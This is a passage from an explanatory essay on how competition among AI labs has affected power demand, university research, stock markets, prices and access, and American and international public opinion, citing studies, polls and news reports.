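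Most of this demand for power comes from the size of the models and the number of people using them, so even a lab with no rivals would need a lot of power to serve a popular chatbot. Competition affects how many data centres companies build at once and how carefully they plan them. xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis before the county issued a permit for them in July 2025, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. In Georgia, three residents of Effingham County are suing over a $20 billion data centre planned for OpenAI near two elementary schools. They allege that officials advanced the project without adequate public scrutiny (IBTimes UK, *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings*, 2026), but no court has ruled on the claim.

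### Universities

University researchers built AlexNet, but by the time of GPT-3 only companies could afford to train the largest models. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020.

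Ahmed and colleagues worry that companies will direct research towards profitable questions and that fewer people will be able to study AI in the public interest. Hao makes a similar complaint, that labs control what people can know. These concerns became more serious in 2023, when OpenAI and Google began to keep technical details secret, because outsiders could then neither build the leading models nor read how they worked.

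Defenders can reply that companies have given universities better tools than universities could have made themselves. Researchers can download Llama or DeepSeek's models and study them on modest hardware, and Google's decision to publish the transformer benefited everyone in the field. But downloading a finished model doesn't let a university test how different training data would have changed it, and companies can stop releasing models whenever they like.

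Computing costs would have pushed large-model development out of universities even without a race, and most of that shift happened before ChatGPT. Competition had more to do with researchers leaving for industry, because companies bidding against one another for them soon offered far more than a professor earns.

### Stock markets and AI spending

The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, made up close to 30 per cent of its value, the highest share in 50 years. The Bank thought this concentration left share prices vulnerable to a fall if people became less optimistic about AI. The largest technology companies also depend on one another. Microsoft, for example, is both a part-owner of OpenAI and one of its main suppliers, so disappointing sales at OpenAI would hurt it in both roles.

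In the autumn of 2026 investors became less optimistic. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November and closed about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters blamed the fall on worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than a month earlier.

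Exposure to a crash in AI shares is one of the race's most direct effects on people with pensions or savings in index funds, who own these shares whether or not they chose to. Railways and the internet remained useful after their own crashes, as defenders of the spending can point out, but the people who lost money were often not the ones who benefited later.

Competition is probably an important cause here. Building very large models is expensive in any case, but a company that expects a rival to build first has more reason to build before it knows what customers will pay. A company that waited for the revenue would risk less money but might lose the market. Investors also reacted to politics and borrowing costs, so AI alone does not explain the falls.

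### Lower prices and wider access

The clearest benefit of competition is lower prices. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a widely used test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07, for a Google model, in October 2024. That is a drop of more than 280-fold.

Cheaper chips explain little of that fall, since Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power a given sum buys only roughly doubles in two years. Most of the saving must have come from smaller models, better training and more efficient software. Competition forced labs to pass on much of this saving, which a company without rivals could have kept. The pressure has continued. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well at agentic coding as Anthropic's best models, at about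 half the cost per task.

Access has widened too. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16 per cent used it daily. Many people use chatbots without paying, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the models Meta and DeepSeek have released. Google's caution before ChatGPT suggests that the public would have waited longer for this access if one company had controlled the technology.

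Some of the low prices may not last. OpenAI's commitments to its suppliers are many times its revenue, so investors are paying for part of what its customers receive. If the weaker labs run out of money, the survivors will be able to charge more. The competition that lowers prices also gives labs a reason to test less before a release.

### What Americans think

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys. In each, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

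These polls are good evidence that people want slower development, since the answers agree across pollsters and parties. They are weaker evidence about the race, because someone who says "too fast" may be thinking of rivalry between labs, or of a job, a child's homework or a data centre down the road. People can also want slower progress while using the products, as many American workers evidently do.

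Opinion also differs between countries that have access to many of the same models. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This difference would be hard to explain if the labs' hurry were the main reason for the unease, so local jobs, politics and trust in government probably matter as well.
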